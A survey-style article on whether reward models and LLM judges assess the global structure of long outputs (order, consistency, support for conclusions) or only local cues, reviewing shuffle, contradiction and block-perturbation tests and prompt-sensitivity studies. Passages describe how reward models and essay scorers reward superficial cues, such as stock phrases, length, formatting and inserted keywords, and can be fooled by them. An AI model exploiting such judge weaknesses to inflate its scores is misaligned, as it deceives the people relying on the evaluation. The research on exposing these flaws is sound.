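# Whether learned judges assess the global structure of long outputs or only local cues

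## Learned judges, and the difference between local and global quality

A learned judge is a machine-learning model that scores or ranks texts. Developers of language models use such judges when paying people to read everything would cost too much. The texts were once a paragraph or two long, but they now include reports, stories and summaries of several thousand words. A text of that length can be well written sentence by sentence and still fail as a whole, and a high score does not show whether the judge was responding to the sentences or to the whole text.

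### Reward models and LLM judges

A reward model scores a response to a prompt. Developers train it on pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one a person or another model preferred. Its main use is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which a language model is trained to produce responses that score highly. *Long-form RewardBench* (Huang, He and colleagues, 2026) also lists data filtering and uses while a model is answering, such as picking the best of several drafts.

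The most common design is the sequence classifier, which outputs a score without an explanation. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), developers usually take a language model and add a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the last token (a word or piece of a word) into a single number.

An LLM judge is a general-purpose language model prompted to evaluate a text. The prompt contains the text, the criteria and a request for a verdict. Under the broad definition in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), the verdict can be a score, a choice, a label or a sentence. Anyone can change the criteria by editing the prompt, whereas a reward model's training data fixes its criteria. Generative reward models, which *RightDiff* (2026) treats as a separate family, fall between the two because developers train them to judge,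 but they write out an assessment before giving a preference.

A pointwise judge scores one text at a time, a pairwise judge picks the better of two, and a listwise judge puts several in order. *JudgeStealer* (2026) points out that both reward models and LLM judges can work in all three formats, because pointwise scores can be sorted into a ranking. *Small Reward Models via Backward Inference* (2026) describes combining pairwise verdicts into a ranking through voting or a tournament. In the work that Gu and colleagues survey, LLM judges agreed with people more closely when comparing two texts than when scoring each one alone.

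### Local cues and global structure

A local cue is a feature identifiable from a single sentence or paragraph, from the transition between two neighbouring sentences, or from surface properties such as total length and formatting. Global structure consists of properties that depend on distant parts of a text taken together.

Linguists made a similar distinction decades before learned judges existed. *Cohesion in English* (Halliday and Hasan, 1976) catalogues the ties that bind sentences to one another. A pronoun refers back to a name, "one" in "the blue one" replaces a noun, or a speaker omits words that the listener can supply. "But", "so" and "then" mark how one statement relates to the next, and repeated or related words keep a subject in view. A reader can usually check such a tie by looking at the two places it connects.

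*Episodes as Units of Discourse Analysis* (van Dijk, 1981) distinguishes local from global coherence. A sequence of statements is locally coherent if the facts it describes are related, for instance because one is a condition of another. It is globally coherent if a more general statement, a "macroproposition", covers the whole sequence. Readers form macropropositions by deleting detail, generalizing over it, or constructing a larger event out of its parts, and they can repeat the process on the results. The highest-level macropropositions are roughly what a good summary would contain. Van Dijk applied this analysis to a *Newsweek* article about American policy in Latin America after Reagan's election. He divided it into 39 episodes, then merged those into 22 and finally 13, roughly matching the article's 11 paragraphs.

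Local coherence proved much easier to compute. *Modeling Local Coherence* (Barzilay and Lapata, 2008) gives a full account of the entity grid, which the two had first described in 2005. The grid is a table with a row for each sentence and a column for each person or thing in the text. Each cell records whether the entity is the subject of that sentence (S), its object (O), present in some other role (X) or absent (–). In their example, a six-sentence news summary about the antitrust case against Microsoft, the column for Microsoft is S O S S – S and the column for the trial is O – – – – X. The program counts the transitions down the columns. With 15 entities and five steps between sentences, there are 75 transitions of length two. Six of them go from subject to absent, so that transition gets the value 6/75, or 0.08. Together these values describe the text, and a learning algorithm finds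 which values go with coherent writing.

Barzilay and Lapata's best models used transitions spanning at most three sentences. Barzilay and Lapata took local coherence to be necessary for global coherence but did not assume it was enough to determine the right order of a text. *A Unified Local and Global Model for Discourse Coherence* (Elsner, Austerweil and Charniak, 2007) had already explained that local models are good at finding sentences that belong near each other but have trouble identifying where a document begins or ends and handling topic shifts at paragraph breaks.

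For judging reports and stories, global structure needs to include more than a common theme. It has four parts, and one example can illustrate them all. Suppose a hospital commissions a 3,000-word report on whether to buy a second MRI scanner this year.

- Order: the report has to explain the current scanner's workload before it relies on it, and an account of the past five years has to run in a sequence the reader can follow.
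- Support for conclusions: the recommendation has to follow from the evidence in the body.
- Internal consistency: page eight must not contradict page two.
- Fit to the question: a fine essay on what MRI scanners can do would not answer the hospital.

Now suppose that page two gives the scanner's use last year as 62% of its available hours, with free slots on most afternoons. Page eight recommends buying a second machine because the first is running at 94% of capacity. Each paragraph is clear and specific, and each connects to its neighbours. But the recommendation rests on a figure that conflicts with page two, and a hospital that followed it might buy an expensive machine it does not need.

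In a consistent version, page two would instead give 94%, "with no free slots on most afternoons". A judge that used only local cues would score the two versions alike, say 8 out of 10 each, while a judge that assessed the whole text might give the consistent version 8 and the contradictory one 3. The entity grid can't distinguish them either. The versions differ only in one number and the word "no", so every noun keeps its position and grammatical role, and the grids are identical.

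The four parts require different things of a judge, which could be good at one and poor at another. A judge needs only two passages to catch the contradiction, however far apart they are, but may need most of the report to decide whether a recommendation has enough support.

Instructions for LLM judges do not always separate local from global quality. A widely used prompt for rating the coherence of summaries, which *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reproduces, requires a summary to build "from sentence to sentence to a coherent body of information about a topic". That phrase describes both the connections between sentences and the summary as a whole, so a judge could follow it conscientiously at either level.

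### Why preference training leaves the matter open

One might hope that training settles the question: if people prefer well-organized reports, a reward model trained on their preferences should learn to value organization. The mathematics does not guarantee this. Most reward models use a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If r(a) and r(b) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a reader prefers a is

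P(a beats b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

Two responses with equal scores each have a 50% probability of beating the other. A lead of 1 raises the higher-scoring response's probability to 73%, a lead of 2 to 88%, and a lead of 4 to 98%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. Training adjusts the model to reduce the loss, which for each pair is −log P(chosen beats rejected). This loss is close to zero when the chosen response has a large lead, regardless of what produced the lead.

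A toy reward model scores each response as r = uL + vG, where L measures local polish, G measures global structure, and training sets the weights u and v. If the chosen response in every training pair is one unit better on both features, its score is higher by u + v. A model with u = 4 and v = 0, which ignores structure, then has the same loss as a model with u = 0 and v = 4, which ignores polish. Adding more pairs of this type cannot distinguish the two models.

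A label records only which response won, not why, so what a judge learns will probably depend on which feature is easier to pick up. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) notes that each pair's influence on training is proportional to 1 − P, where P is the probability the model already gives to the right answer. At the start that factor is 0.5. Once polish alone has given the preferred response a score lead of 4, the factor is 0.018, about 28 times smaller. If the model picks up local polish early, little training signal remains for learning anything harder. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) gives an example from mathematics, where checking an answer takes work and reward models rely instead on how detailed the solution is.

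The argument weakens when the two features don't always favour the same response. Suppose that in one pair out of ten the better-structured response is the less polished one, and readers still choose it. A model that uses only L can then do no better than a lead of about 2.2, which leaves an average loss of 0.33, while a model that uses G can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero. Training on these pairs does push the model towards structure, so it matters a great deal how developers put the pairs together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that if all the rejected responses are obviously bad, a reward model may learn crude preferences about format and miss subtler matters such as truthfulness.

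Collecting more preference pairs from the same source does not help, because the new pairs will share the patterns that make a model rely on the wrong features. *Selective Tie Learning* (Moya, Matlia and colleagues, 2026) analyses the same logistic loss in direct preference optimization, a method that trains a language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The paper distinguishes core features, which determine the preference, from spurious ones, which only accompany it. A spurious feature gains weight either because chosen responses have more of it on average, or because it correlates with a core feature and so helps predict the preference. One remedy is to add ties, which are pairs that match on the core features and differ only on the spurious ones, with each response labelled the winner half the time. Local polish is hard to classify under this scheme because readers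 do care about clear sentences, which makes polish a legitimate reason to prefer a text, but it can also act as a proxy for a better reason.

Direct evidence shows that reward models take such shortcuts, at least with style. *UNMASK* (2026) found that in one set of mathematics comparisons, the phrase "let me help you solve this step by step" multiplied a response's odds of being chosen by 22.7. In *Patterning in Practice*, Wang, Donoway and Murfet (2026) trained a reward model on Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model from 2024, and tested it on pairs of correct and incorrect answers in different styles. It picked the correct answer 87.6% of the time when that answer was longer or more heavily formatted, 70.6% when the styles matched, and 42.4% when the incorrect answer had the richer style. Guessing would have given 50%. The preference data behind such models favors length only mildly, with the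 longer response winning 56 to 63% of the time across open datasets, according to 2024 figures that Wang and colleagues cite. These results show that the shortcut exists for chat, code, mathematics and safety answers, but not how a reward model treats the argument of a long report. Most older benchmarks for reward models contain nothing longer than a few hundred tokens.

The model's design doesn't settle whether it assesses global structure either. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) describes a standard recipe in which developers apply the loss only to the output at the final token and discard the outputs at all the others. The internal state at the final token can draw on everything before it, so a sequence classifier could in principle detect an inconsistency between page two and page eight. But comparing two 3,000-word reports produces only one label, which doesn't indicate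 where the problems are.

All of this applies most directly to reward models. An off-the-shelf LLM judge has usually had preference training too, but for answering well rather than for grading. It can also be instructed to look for contradictions, though experiments are needed to show whether it does.

### What would count as evidence

The natural way to test whether a judge assesses global structure is to change one property of a text and measure how the judge's score changes. This perturbation test can show that the score depends on global structure only if it meets three conditions.

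A test shows that a judge assesses global structure only if the score falls when the structure is damaged and falls by less under a benign control, a matching change that alters the wording but leaves the structure intact. The damage must also be undetectable from any single sentence or transition.

The scanner report shows why the control matters. Take the sound version, make one copy with the contradiction, and make another with a harmless edit of the same size on page two, such as a different installation date that nothing else depends on. Three imaginary judges might score them like this:

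| Version of the report | Judge A | Judge B | Judge C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound original | 8.0 | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Contradiction added | 7.9 | 4.5 | 5.0 |
| Harmless edit | 7.9 | 7.8 | 5.1 |

Judge A does not detect the contradiction. Judge C's score drops for the contradiction, but it drops almost as much for the harmless change of date (bottom row). Only judge B's score drops clearly more for the contradiction than for the change of date (3.5 points against 0.2).

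The damaged copy and the control should match in length, because shortening a text can change its score by itself. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) tested whether LLM judges of relevance respond to form by rewriting short passages while keeping their meaning. Active and passive versions had nearly identical effects, but summarizing a passage consistently lowered its relevance labels.

Local giveaways are easy to create by accident. If the editor had changed 94% to 62% and left "with no free slots" in place, the sentence itself would look odd and a purely local judge could mark it down. Shuffling sentences, a common way to damage a text, leaves pronouns far from the names they refer to. Training can also produce a misleading pass. Laban, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Can Transformer Models Measure Coherence In Text?*, argue that a model trained to recognize shuffled text probably learns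 the marks of shuffling instead of how to measure coherence.

A score that does not fall after a text is damaged also has several possible explanations. The judge may not have detected the damage, may have detected it but given it little weight, or may have used a scale too coarse to show a small drop. An LLM judge's written reasons can help distinguish these cases, as can a pairwise comparison of the original and damaged versions.

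This research often reports AUC, the probability that a judge scores a randomly chosen good text above a randomly chosen bad one. Suppose a judge gives two sound reports 8 and 6, and two damaged ones 7 and 5. Of the four ways to pair a sound report with a damaged one, the sound report scores higher in three (8 against 7, 8 against 5, 6 against 5), so the AUC is 75%. A tie counts as half, and random scoring would give 50% on average. AUC doesn't measure the size of the gap, so a judge that always scored sound reports a hundredth of a point above damaged ones would get 100%.

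Kendall's tau measures the agreement between two rankings. It is the number of pairs of items that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. If experts rank four reports A, B, C, D and a judge ranks them A, C, B, D, five of the six pairs agree and one disagrees, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and 0 means that as many pairs agree as disagree.

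Researchers also use tau to compare a rearranged text with its original, but Elsner and colleagues noticed that it can fail to distinguish random disorder from the movement of whole paragraphs. For six sentences numbered 1 to 6, the order 4 5 6 1 2 3 swaps two intact blocks and keeps four of the five original joins between sentences, while the order 3 6 2 5 1 4 keeps none. Tau is −0.2 for both, although a judge that looked only at joins would find one bad transition in the first text and five in the second.

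## Tests that shuffle or damage a text

The simplest way to damage a text's structure is to shuffle its sentences. Barzilay and Lapata set the standard form of this test, in which a program must tell an article from a shuffled copy. Researchers have since shuffled larger blocks, swapped in sections from other documents and planted contradictions. Judges have improved a lot on these tests since 2021, but most of the evidence comes from texts of a page or less.

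### Essay scorers that ignored order

Schools and testing companies used learned judges to grade essays well before developers used them to train chatbots. In *Automatic Essay Scoring Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive*, Singla, Parekh and colleagues (2021) tested three scoring models on a public collection of essays by high-school students. The essays answered eight questions, and their average length ranged from 150 to 650 words depending on the question. The first model, SkipFlow (2018), had a component meant to capture how an essay flows. The second, a memory network (2017), compared each essay with stored examples of every grade. The third added a small scoring layer to BERT, a 2018 language model, and was an early forerunner of today's sequence classifiers.

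Shuffling the sentences changed the scores by 10% for SkipFlow, 2% for the memory network and 3% for the BERT model. Nearly half of the scores that changed went up. Two experts in language testing compared a sample of damaged essays with the originals and agreed that the scores should fall. In most of their comments, they said they could no longer understand the text.

These models did not rely even on local cues such as well-made sentences, since shuffling the individual words had about the same effect as shuffling the sentences. In one demonstration, the researchers kept only the 40% of an essay's words that contributed most to its score and scrambled them. The three models gave the scrambled words 26, 15 and 5 points out of 30, compared with 25, 16 and 4 for the original essay.

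The models that Singla and colleagues tested had mostly learned which words turn up in good essays. The researchers identified the influential words with integrated gradients, a method that divides an essay's score among its words. Reordering the sentences barely changed each word's share. For the BERT model, agreement with human graders stayed within 95% of its original level after the researchers deleted the least influential quarter of the words. Adding the claim that the world is flat to the start of an essay left its score unchanged on one model and raised it by a point on the other two. Adding the words "loyalty gratitude friendship" raised SkipFlow's score for every essay on one question, by half the scale on average.

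As a defence, Singla and colleagues proposed screening essays with GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, because scrambled text is harder to predict than normal text. A more informative shuffle test, published the same year as their proposal, also relied on predictability.

### Shuffling blocks of sentences

Laban and colleagues wanted a test that would become harder for a program but not for a person. Their k-block shuffle test has five steps:

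1. Cut a document to its first 20 sentences.
2. Divide these into consecutive blocks of k sentences.
3. Put the blocks in a random order, leaving the order inside each block alone.
4. Have a language model compute the probability of each word given the words before it, and add up the logarithms to get one score for the original and one for the shuffled copy.
5. Count the model as correct if the shuffled copy has the lower score. Guessing would be right half the time.

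Shuffling blocks of k sentences is the ordinary shuffle test when k is 1. Larger blocks preserve most of the joins between neighbouring sentences. A text of 20 sentences has 19 joins. If the sentences are shuffled individually, each join has a 1 in 20 chance of staying intact, so about 18 break. With four blocks of five, the 16 joins inside blocks cannot break, and each of the other three has a 1 in 4 chance of staying intact, so only about two break. The text is still in the wrong order, but a judge that looks only at joins has roughly an eighth as many broken joins to detect.

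The table gives the percentage of correct answers for GPT-2 medium and for human readers.

| Reader and text | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 3 | k = 4 | k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, Wall Street Journal | 97.5 | 94.5 | 93.0 | 96.0 | 94.0 |
| GPT-2 medium, Wall Street Journal | 95.3 | 91.4 | 89.5 | 87.4 | 85.3 |
| GPT-2 medium, US legislation | 98.7 | 98.0 | 96.9 | 95.9 | 94.5 |
| GPT-2 medium, Reddit stories | 89.5 | 76.9 | 66.1 | 59.1 | 53.8 |
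| GPT-2 medium, average of the three | 94.5 | 88.8 | 84.2 | 80.8 | 77.9 |

The paper's summary compares human accuracy of around 95% with the model's average, which fell from about 94% to 78%. But people took the test only on Wall Street Journal articles, where the model fell from 95.3% to 85.3%, so the like-for-like gap at the largest block size is about 9 points, not 16. On Reddit stories the model did little better than guessing, but nobody measured human accuracy on them, and some may make sense in more than one order. Legislation may have been so easy because bills usually have numbered sections.

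The human result is reliable for the articles it covers, since at least two annotators read each of the 500 documents, 100 for every block size, and they agreed closely. They took about 40% longer on documents shuffled in blocks of three to five sentences than on those with smaller blocks. People could still detect the shuffling when most neighboring sentences stayed together, but they had to read more carefully.

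The scorer in this experiment was a raw language model from 2019 that was not instructed to assess anything, so the results do not carry over to a current LLM judge. Still, if a judge's accuracy falls steeply as the blocks grow while people's accuracy holds steady, the judge is probably relying on the joins between blocks.

Laban and colleagues based their warning about training on an experiment with RoBERTa-large, another language model from 2019. After ten minutes of training on original and shuffled Wall Street Journal articles, using one graphics processor, the model identified 97.8% of shuffled articles, about the same as a person. It could have done this without following any article from beginning to end. News stories normally open with people's full names and an account of what happened, so a model trained on thousands of shuffled stories could learn to tell from the first sentence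 alone that a story beginning "He also said" is out of order. Such a model would pass the shuffle test and still give the highest score to a report with a normal opening and a muddled argument.

For this reason, the k-block test excludes any model trained on shuffled text. Laban and colleagues cite Mohiuddin and colleagues (2020), who found that higher accuracy on shuffled articles did not necessarily lead to better rankings of machine-written summaries. The same caution applies to a reward model whose developers create "bad" examples by scrambling good ones.

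### Contradictions, reversals and seven other kinds of damage

Shuffling leaves every statement in a text intact, so it can't show whether a judge notices that two statements conflict. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation*, built a broader test. They collected 500 passages from web pages, Wikipedia and Reddit, each with 100 to 400 words and at least four sentences, and damaged them in nine ways:

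- Contradiction: a rewritten sentence conflicts with another sentence that stays in the passage.
- Causal reversal: cause and effect change places.
- Broken transition: a fluent sentence does not fit what came before it.
- Topic drift: a sentence goes off the subject.
- Sentence permutation: sentences change places.
- Word shuffle: words change places within a sentence.
- Repetition: sentences appear twice.
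- Model mixture: sentences from weak text generators (diffusion language models) replace some of the originals.
- Document mixture: sentences from unrelated human documents replace some of the originals.

An open language model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, made the first four kinds of edit, changing one, two or three sentences per passage. Simple rules produced the rest, at severities from 10% of the sentences up to all of them. The benign control was a paraphrase of one, two or three sentences that kept their claims and order.

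Liu and colleagues were mainly testing CHORD, a metric of their own that compares whole collections of texts. It feeds each passage to a language model, Qwen3.5-27B (February 2026), inside a prompt that asks for the passage's meaning in one word, considering its coherence and the ordering of its ideas. CHORD ignores the word the model would produce. It takes the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, a list of 5,120 numbers, and treats it as the passage's position in a space. The distance between a test collection G and a human-written reference collection R is then

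distance = average k(g, g′) + average k(r, r′) − 2 × average k(g, r)

Here k measures how close two passages are, from nearly 0 for distant ones to 1 for identical ones. If passages are on average as close to the other collection as to their own, the distance between the collections is about zero. If average closeness is 0.8 within each collection and 0.6 between them, the distance is 0.8 + 0.8 − 2 × 0.6 = 0.4.

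The metrics use different units, so Liu and colleagues converted every result to a common scale. They measured the distance between two random sets of undamaged human passages 200 times, which gave a mean and a standard deviation for ordinary variation. A metric's z-score is how many of those standard deviations a result is above the mean. A metric "detects" a kind of damage if its z-score is higher for the damaged collection than for the most heavily paraphrased one, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is entirely above zero.

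An appendix to the CHORD paper tests two LLM judges built on the same Qwen3.5-27B model; CHORD itself is not an LLM judge. The direct judge rates a passage from 0 to 10 for logical consistency, flow and overall quality. G-Eval, adapted from a method published in 2023, applies a standard coherence rubric and averages the possible ratings from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the model gives each. For both judges, a collection's result is the difference between its mean rating and the mean for human text. The table shows z-scores at the highest severity, with an extra column for CHORD at the lowest. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for GPT-2 to predict, and UniEval is a trained evaluator from 2022.

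| Damage | Perplexity | UniEval coherence | Direct judge | G-Eval | CHORD | CHORD, lowest severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal reversal | 0.8 | −0.2 | 9.5 | 5.2 | 25.6 | 6.5 |
| Contradiction | 1.1 | 1.8 | 16.2 | 9.9 | 84.3 | 28.1 |
| Broken transition | 0.5 | 4.3 | 26.0 | 33.9 | 331 | 200 |
| Topic drift | 1.8 | 11.2 | 16.9 | 18.8 | 79.7 | 35.1 |
| Sentence permutation | 7.4 | 6.5 | 28.1 | 41.4 | 358 | 67.1 |
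| Word shuffle | 46.9 | 41.1 | 40.0 | 49.2 | 740 | 43.3 |
| Repetition | 62.4 | 23.2 | 42.6 | 62.2 | 857 | 293 |
| Model mixture | 62.4 | 47.9 | 49.0 | 75.4 | 1150 | 482 |
| Document mixture | 35.9 | 21.1 | 53.0 | 77.6 | 1082 | 479 |
| Paraphrase (control) | 1.4 | 1.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 6.0 | 2.2 |

The older methods miss the damage that matters most in a long report. Perplexity is highly sensitive to scrambled words and repeated sentences but does not distinguish contradictions from paraphrases. Four other established metrics (word entropy, MAUVE, Fréchet-BERT Distance and a comparison of MiniLM embeddings) detected neither contradictions nor causal reversals. The results for MAUVE, which compares clusters of texts, show why the paraphrase control is necessary. With GPT-2 features, its z-score was 27.6 for contradictions and almost the same, 27.3, for harmless paraphrases. UniEval also missed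 contradictions and causal reversals, even though its prompt asked whether the passage was "coherent and logically consistent".

Both LLM judges detected all nine kinds of damage, and paraphrasing barely changed their ratings. This is the clearest evidence from damage tests that a 2026 judge responds to more than fluent sentences. The direct judge's prompt may have helped, because it lists self-contradiction as a reason for the lowest score. G-Eval had a lower z-score than the direct judge for contradictions and a higher one for broken transitions, but the two judges also use different scales.

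Some of the damage is local. The paper's example of a broken transition ends with "the moon is made of green cheese", which a reader could mark down without seeing the rest of the passage. Its example of a causal reversal changes "You may opt out at any time" to "opt in", which doesn't reverse a cause and might be harmless in some passages. Weak edits like this could partly explain why causal reversal has the lowest z-scores.

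### Detection in a collection and in a single text

The judges' success was measured over collections of 500 passages. Across that many texts, a small average fall in score is clear even if the judge is often wrong about individual ones. The result therefore doesn't show that a judge can reliably pick the better of two drafts.

A rough conversion suggests that the direct judge separates individual intact and damaged passages far less well than "detects all nine" might suggest. With 500 passages in each collection, its z-score of 16.2 for contradictions corresponds to a fall in the mean rating of about two thirds of the standard deviation of individual ratings. If the ratings follow a bell curve and the damage doesn't change their spread, the judge's AUC would be about 68% for contradictions, 61% for causal reversal, 79% for shuffled sentences and 93% for document mixtures. Comparing a passage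 with a damaged copy of itself would be easier, because the topic and style would match.

The damage was also dense, with three sentences in a passage of 100 to 400 words contradicting something else in it at the highest severity. At that density, a 3,000-word report would contain 22 to 90 contradictory sentences, whereas the fault in the hospital's scanner report was one such sentence.

Liu and colleagues report the two judges' results only for the most severe damage, so the results for lighter damage come from CHORD alone. With one changed sentence per passage, CHORD still detected contradictions, broken transitions and topic drift but missed causal reversal. Across all severities, it detected 10 of the 12 conditions edited by the language model and all 28 rule-based ones. The detection rule was strict for light damage because it compared one damaged sentence with three paraphrased ones.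 When Liu and colleagues repeated the edits with Mistral-Small-24B, a model from a different family, CHORD detected 11 of the 12, so it was not merely detecting patterns typical of a related model's writing.

### What the model's internal state contains

CHORD's z-scores are much larger than the judges', even though all three use the same model. This may be because the model's internal state carries more information about coherence than its ratings do. Some evidence supports this. When Liu and colleagues looked at the words the model would have produced after CHORD's prompt, they found that damaging a passage shifted those words towards "incoherent", though often in empty phrases such as "incoherent or coherent". But the internal state also reflects other properties, and CHORD responded more than the judges did to harmless paraphrases (6.0 against 0.3 and 0.6). A large z-score shows that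 two collections are easy to tell apart, but not how much of the difference is due to coherence.

Model size matters most for detecting damage to logical relations. At the highest severity, Qwen3.5-9B detected every kind of damage except causal reversal, while Gemma and Mistral models with 24 to 27 billion parameters detected all nine kinds. The early layers of both Qwen models distinguished only the five rule-based kinds, and the 27B model first separated all nine from paraphrases at layer 38 of 64. Older models could not use the coherence prompt. With GPT-2 XL, CHORD detected 2 of 40 damaged conditions, and in 27 it responded more strongly to the paraphrases than to the damage.

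Reward models usually compute their score from the internal state at the last token. Liu and colleagues measured how strongly this state in Qwen3.5-9B responded to one off-topic sentence inserted at the beginning, middle or end of a passage. Without a prompt, the response was 16.4 times as strong for a sentence at the end as for one at the beginning. With the coherence prompt after the passage, the ratio fell to 1.7. Averaging the states of all the tokens removed the effect of position but left almost no response to the inserted sentence anywhere.

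A reward model built on such a model starts with this bias, even for passages of a few hundred words, though preference training might reduce it.

Agreement with human rankings is a poor substitute for damage tests. Liu and colleagues compared CHORD with 3,240 human choices between texts from eight versions of GPT-2. CHORD's ranking of the eight versions had a correlation of 0.98 with the human ranking of how much sense their texts made. Fréchet-BERT Distance had a correlation of 0.93, even though it missed every contradiction, causal reversal, broken transition and topic drift in the damage test. A metric can use crude signs to rank systems correctly when some write obviously worse text than others.

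### Other judges and longer texts

*DHP Benchmark* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested LLM judges on texts damaged at three levels: characters (deletions and typing errors), words (invented names and bad grammar) and sentences. For summaries, the sentence-level damage included shuffling two sentences or all of them. The judges were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and versions of Llama 3, Vicuna, Mistral and Qwen from about the same period, all long superseded. Each judge rated 100 originals and their damaged copies separately, so it could not compare them.

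The benchmark converts the results to a discernment score, D = log₀.₀₅(p), where p is the probability of seeing score differences at least this large if the damage had no effect. A p of 0.05 gives a score of 1, the pass mark, and a p of 0.0025 gives 2. When a judge rates several qualities, the benchmark combines the p-values using weights from ten specialists, who said which quality each kind of damage should affect. A judge therefore gets more credit for lowering its coherence rating than its relevance rating when the sentences are out of order.

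Most judges passed on average. The hardest set was summaries of scientific articles, where every judge except GPT-4 Turbo scored below 1 on at least one kind of damage. Wang and colleagues do not give a separate result for reordering in their main discussion, so it is unclear whether reordering was the damage the judges missed. There was little to reorder in any case, since the scientific summaries averaged 115 words in five or six sentences, and a second set, of news summaries, averaged 58 words in four.

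The test is also easy to pass. Suppose a judge lowers its rating by one point for 60 damaged summaries and raises it by one point for the other 40. Its p-value would be about 0.023 and its discernment score about 1.26, so it would pass despite preferring the damaged copy in 40% of cases. Wang and colleagues have no benign control for summaries either, so a judge could also pass by marking down any edited text.

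Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *LongEval*, had language models write scientific papers section by section from outlines of real papers that averaged about 4,750 words. To check their judge, Qwen2.5-72B (2024), they took papers by the same model and replaced a growing share of the sections with sections from other generated texts. The judge then rated each paper's "consistency", using a prompt about logical flow, smooth transitions and a consistent argument.

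| Share of sections replaced | 0 | 10% | 20% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency score out of 100 | 84 | 82 | 78 | 65 | 57 | 54 | 50 |

The score falls at every step, and Wu and colleagues take this as evidence that the judge works. The size of the falls is less reassuring. Replacing one section in ten lowered the score by only 2 points. A paper with nine sections in ten replaced still scored 50, and the prompt's own scale describes 5 out of 10 as "generally logical but with occasional inconsistencies". That description does not fit a paper assembled almost entirely from parts of other texts.

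A replaced section also has its own subject and vocabulary, which makes it easier to spot than a flawed step in an argument or events in a misleading order. A judge could notice it by comparing neighbouring sections. Wu and colleagues included no benign control, such as a second version of the same section written from the same outline, so it is hard to tell how much of the early fall came simply from having a different section.

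Wu and colleagues replaced sections but did not reorder them, and the other experiments here used much shorter texts. None of them shows how a judge from 2025 or 2026 would score a report of several thousand words with its paragraphs in the wrong order. The k-block test could be extended to that case, and Laban and colleagues suggested blocks of 20 sentences for longer documents. A 3,000-word report with 150 sentences would make eight blocks. Shuffling them would break only about 6 of the 149 joins between sentences, or 4%, but would put conclusions before their evidence.

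### How much the wording of the prompt matters

A fall in a judge's score means more if the score is otherwise stable. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) reworded the instructions and kept the texts the same. In the coherence part of the benchmark, 25 LLM judges rated 250 short news summaries from 1 to 5. Each judge received two differently worded instructions asking for the same rating, and also received the same instruction twice.

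The repeat is needed because many judges do not always give the same answer to an identical prompt. Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a judge agreed with itself across the two wordings, then subtracted how often it agreed with itself on the repeated prompt. Claude Opus 4.7, for example, gave the same coherence rating 91.6% of the time when the prompt was identical and 73.6% when it was reworded, a difference of −18 percentage points.

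That was typical. The average loss was 18.1 points for coherence, against 5.7 for checking facts, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant passage. Individual judges lost between 6.2 points (Gemini 3.7 Flash) and 33.2 (Llama 3 8B). These figures leave out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time, because an erratic judge has little agreement to lose. DeepSeek V4 Flash, one of those excluded, repeated its coherence rating only 67% of the time. Including such judges lowers the average loss for coherence to 15.8 points, still the largest of the four.

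Some of the gap arises because a five-point scale gives a judge more ways to disagree with itself than a yes-or-no question does. But coherence was still the least stable task when Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the ratings to two categories. The measure counts every change in rating equally, whether from 3 to 4 or from 1 to 5.

Rewording doesn't invalidate the damage tests, because each gave the judge the same instructions for the intact and the damaged text. But it makes the size of a drop in score hard to interpret. If rephrasing the same request can change nearly one rating in five, a one-point difference between two reports may reflect the prompt as much as the reports. A test of a judge's sensitivity to structure should therefore use several wordings and check that the damaged version scores lower under each.

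## Factuality scores and true statements in a misleading order

The judges in the damage tests rated whole passages, but developers who want to know whether a long answer is accurate usually split it into short statements, check each one against a source, and report the share that pass. This procedure, called decomposition, is good at finding false details. But a text can mislead readers even when every statement in it is true, and it would still score 100%.

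### How decomposition works

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, set the pattern that most later methods follow. Their unit is the atomic fact, a short statement carrying one piece of information. Sentences are too coarse for this purpose because 40% of the sentences that ChatGPT wrote for the study mixed supported and unsupported information. The automatic version has four steps:

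1. Ask a language model for a text. Min and colleagues asked for biographies of people with Wikipedia pages.
2. Have a second model split the text into atomic facts.
3. For each fact, retrieve passages from Wikipedia and ask a model whether the fact is true or false.
4. Divide the number of supported facts by the total number of facts.

The result is a measure of precision:

score = supported facts / all facts

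The sentence "Marie Curie was a physicist, born in Warsaw in 1867, who won two Nobel Prizes and died in Paris in 1934" contains six atomic facts: her profession, birthplace, year of birth, prizes, place of death and year of death. Only the place of death is wrong, because she died in a sanatorium in the French Alps. The sentence scores 5/6, or 83%, whereas a checker that accepted or rejected whole sentences would give it zero.

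The biographies averaged 111 to 155 words and 26 to 41 facts, depending on the model. Human checkers scored InstructGPT at 42.5%, ChatGPT at 58.3% and Perplexity AI, which could search the web, at 71.5%. For each model, the best automatic variant came within 2 points of the human score, although it was less reliable on individual facts.

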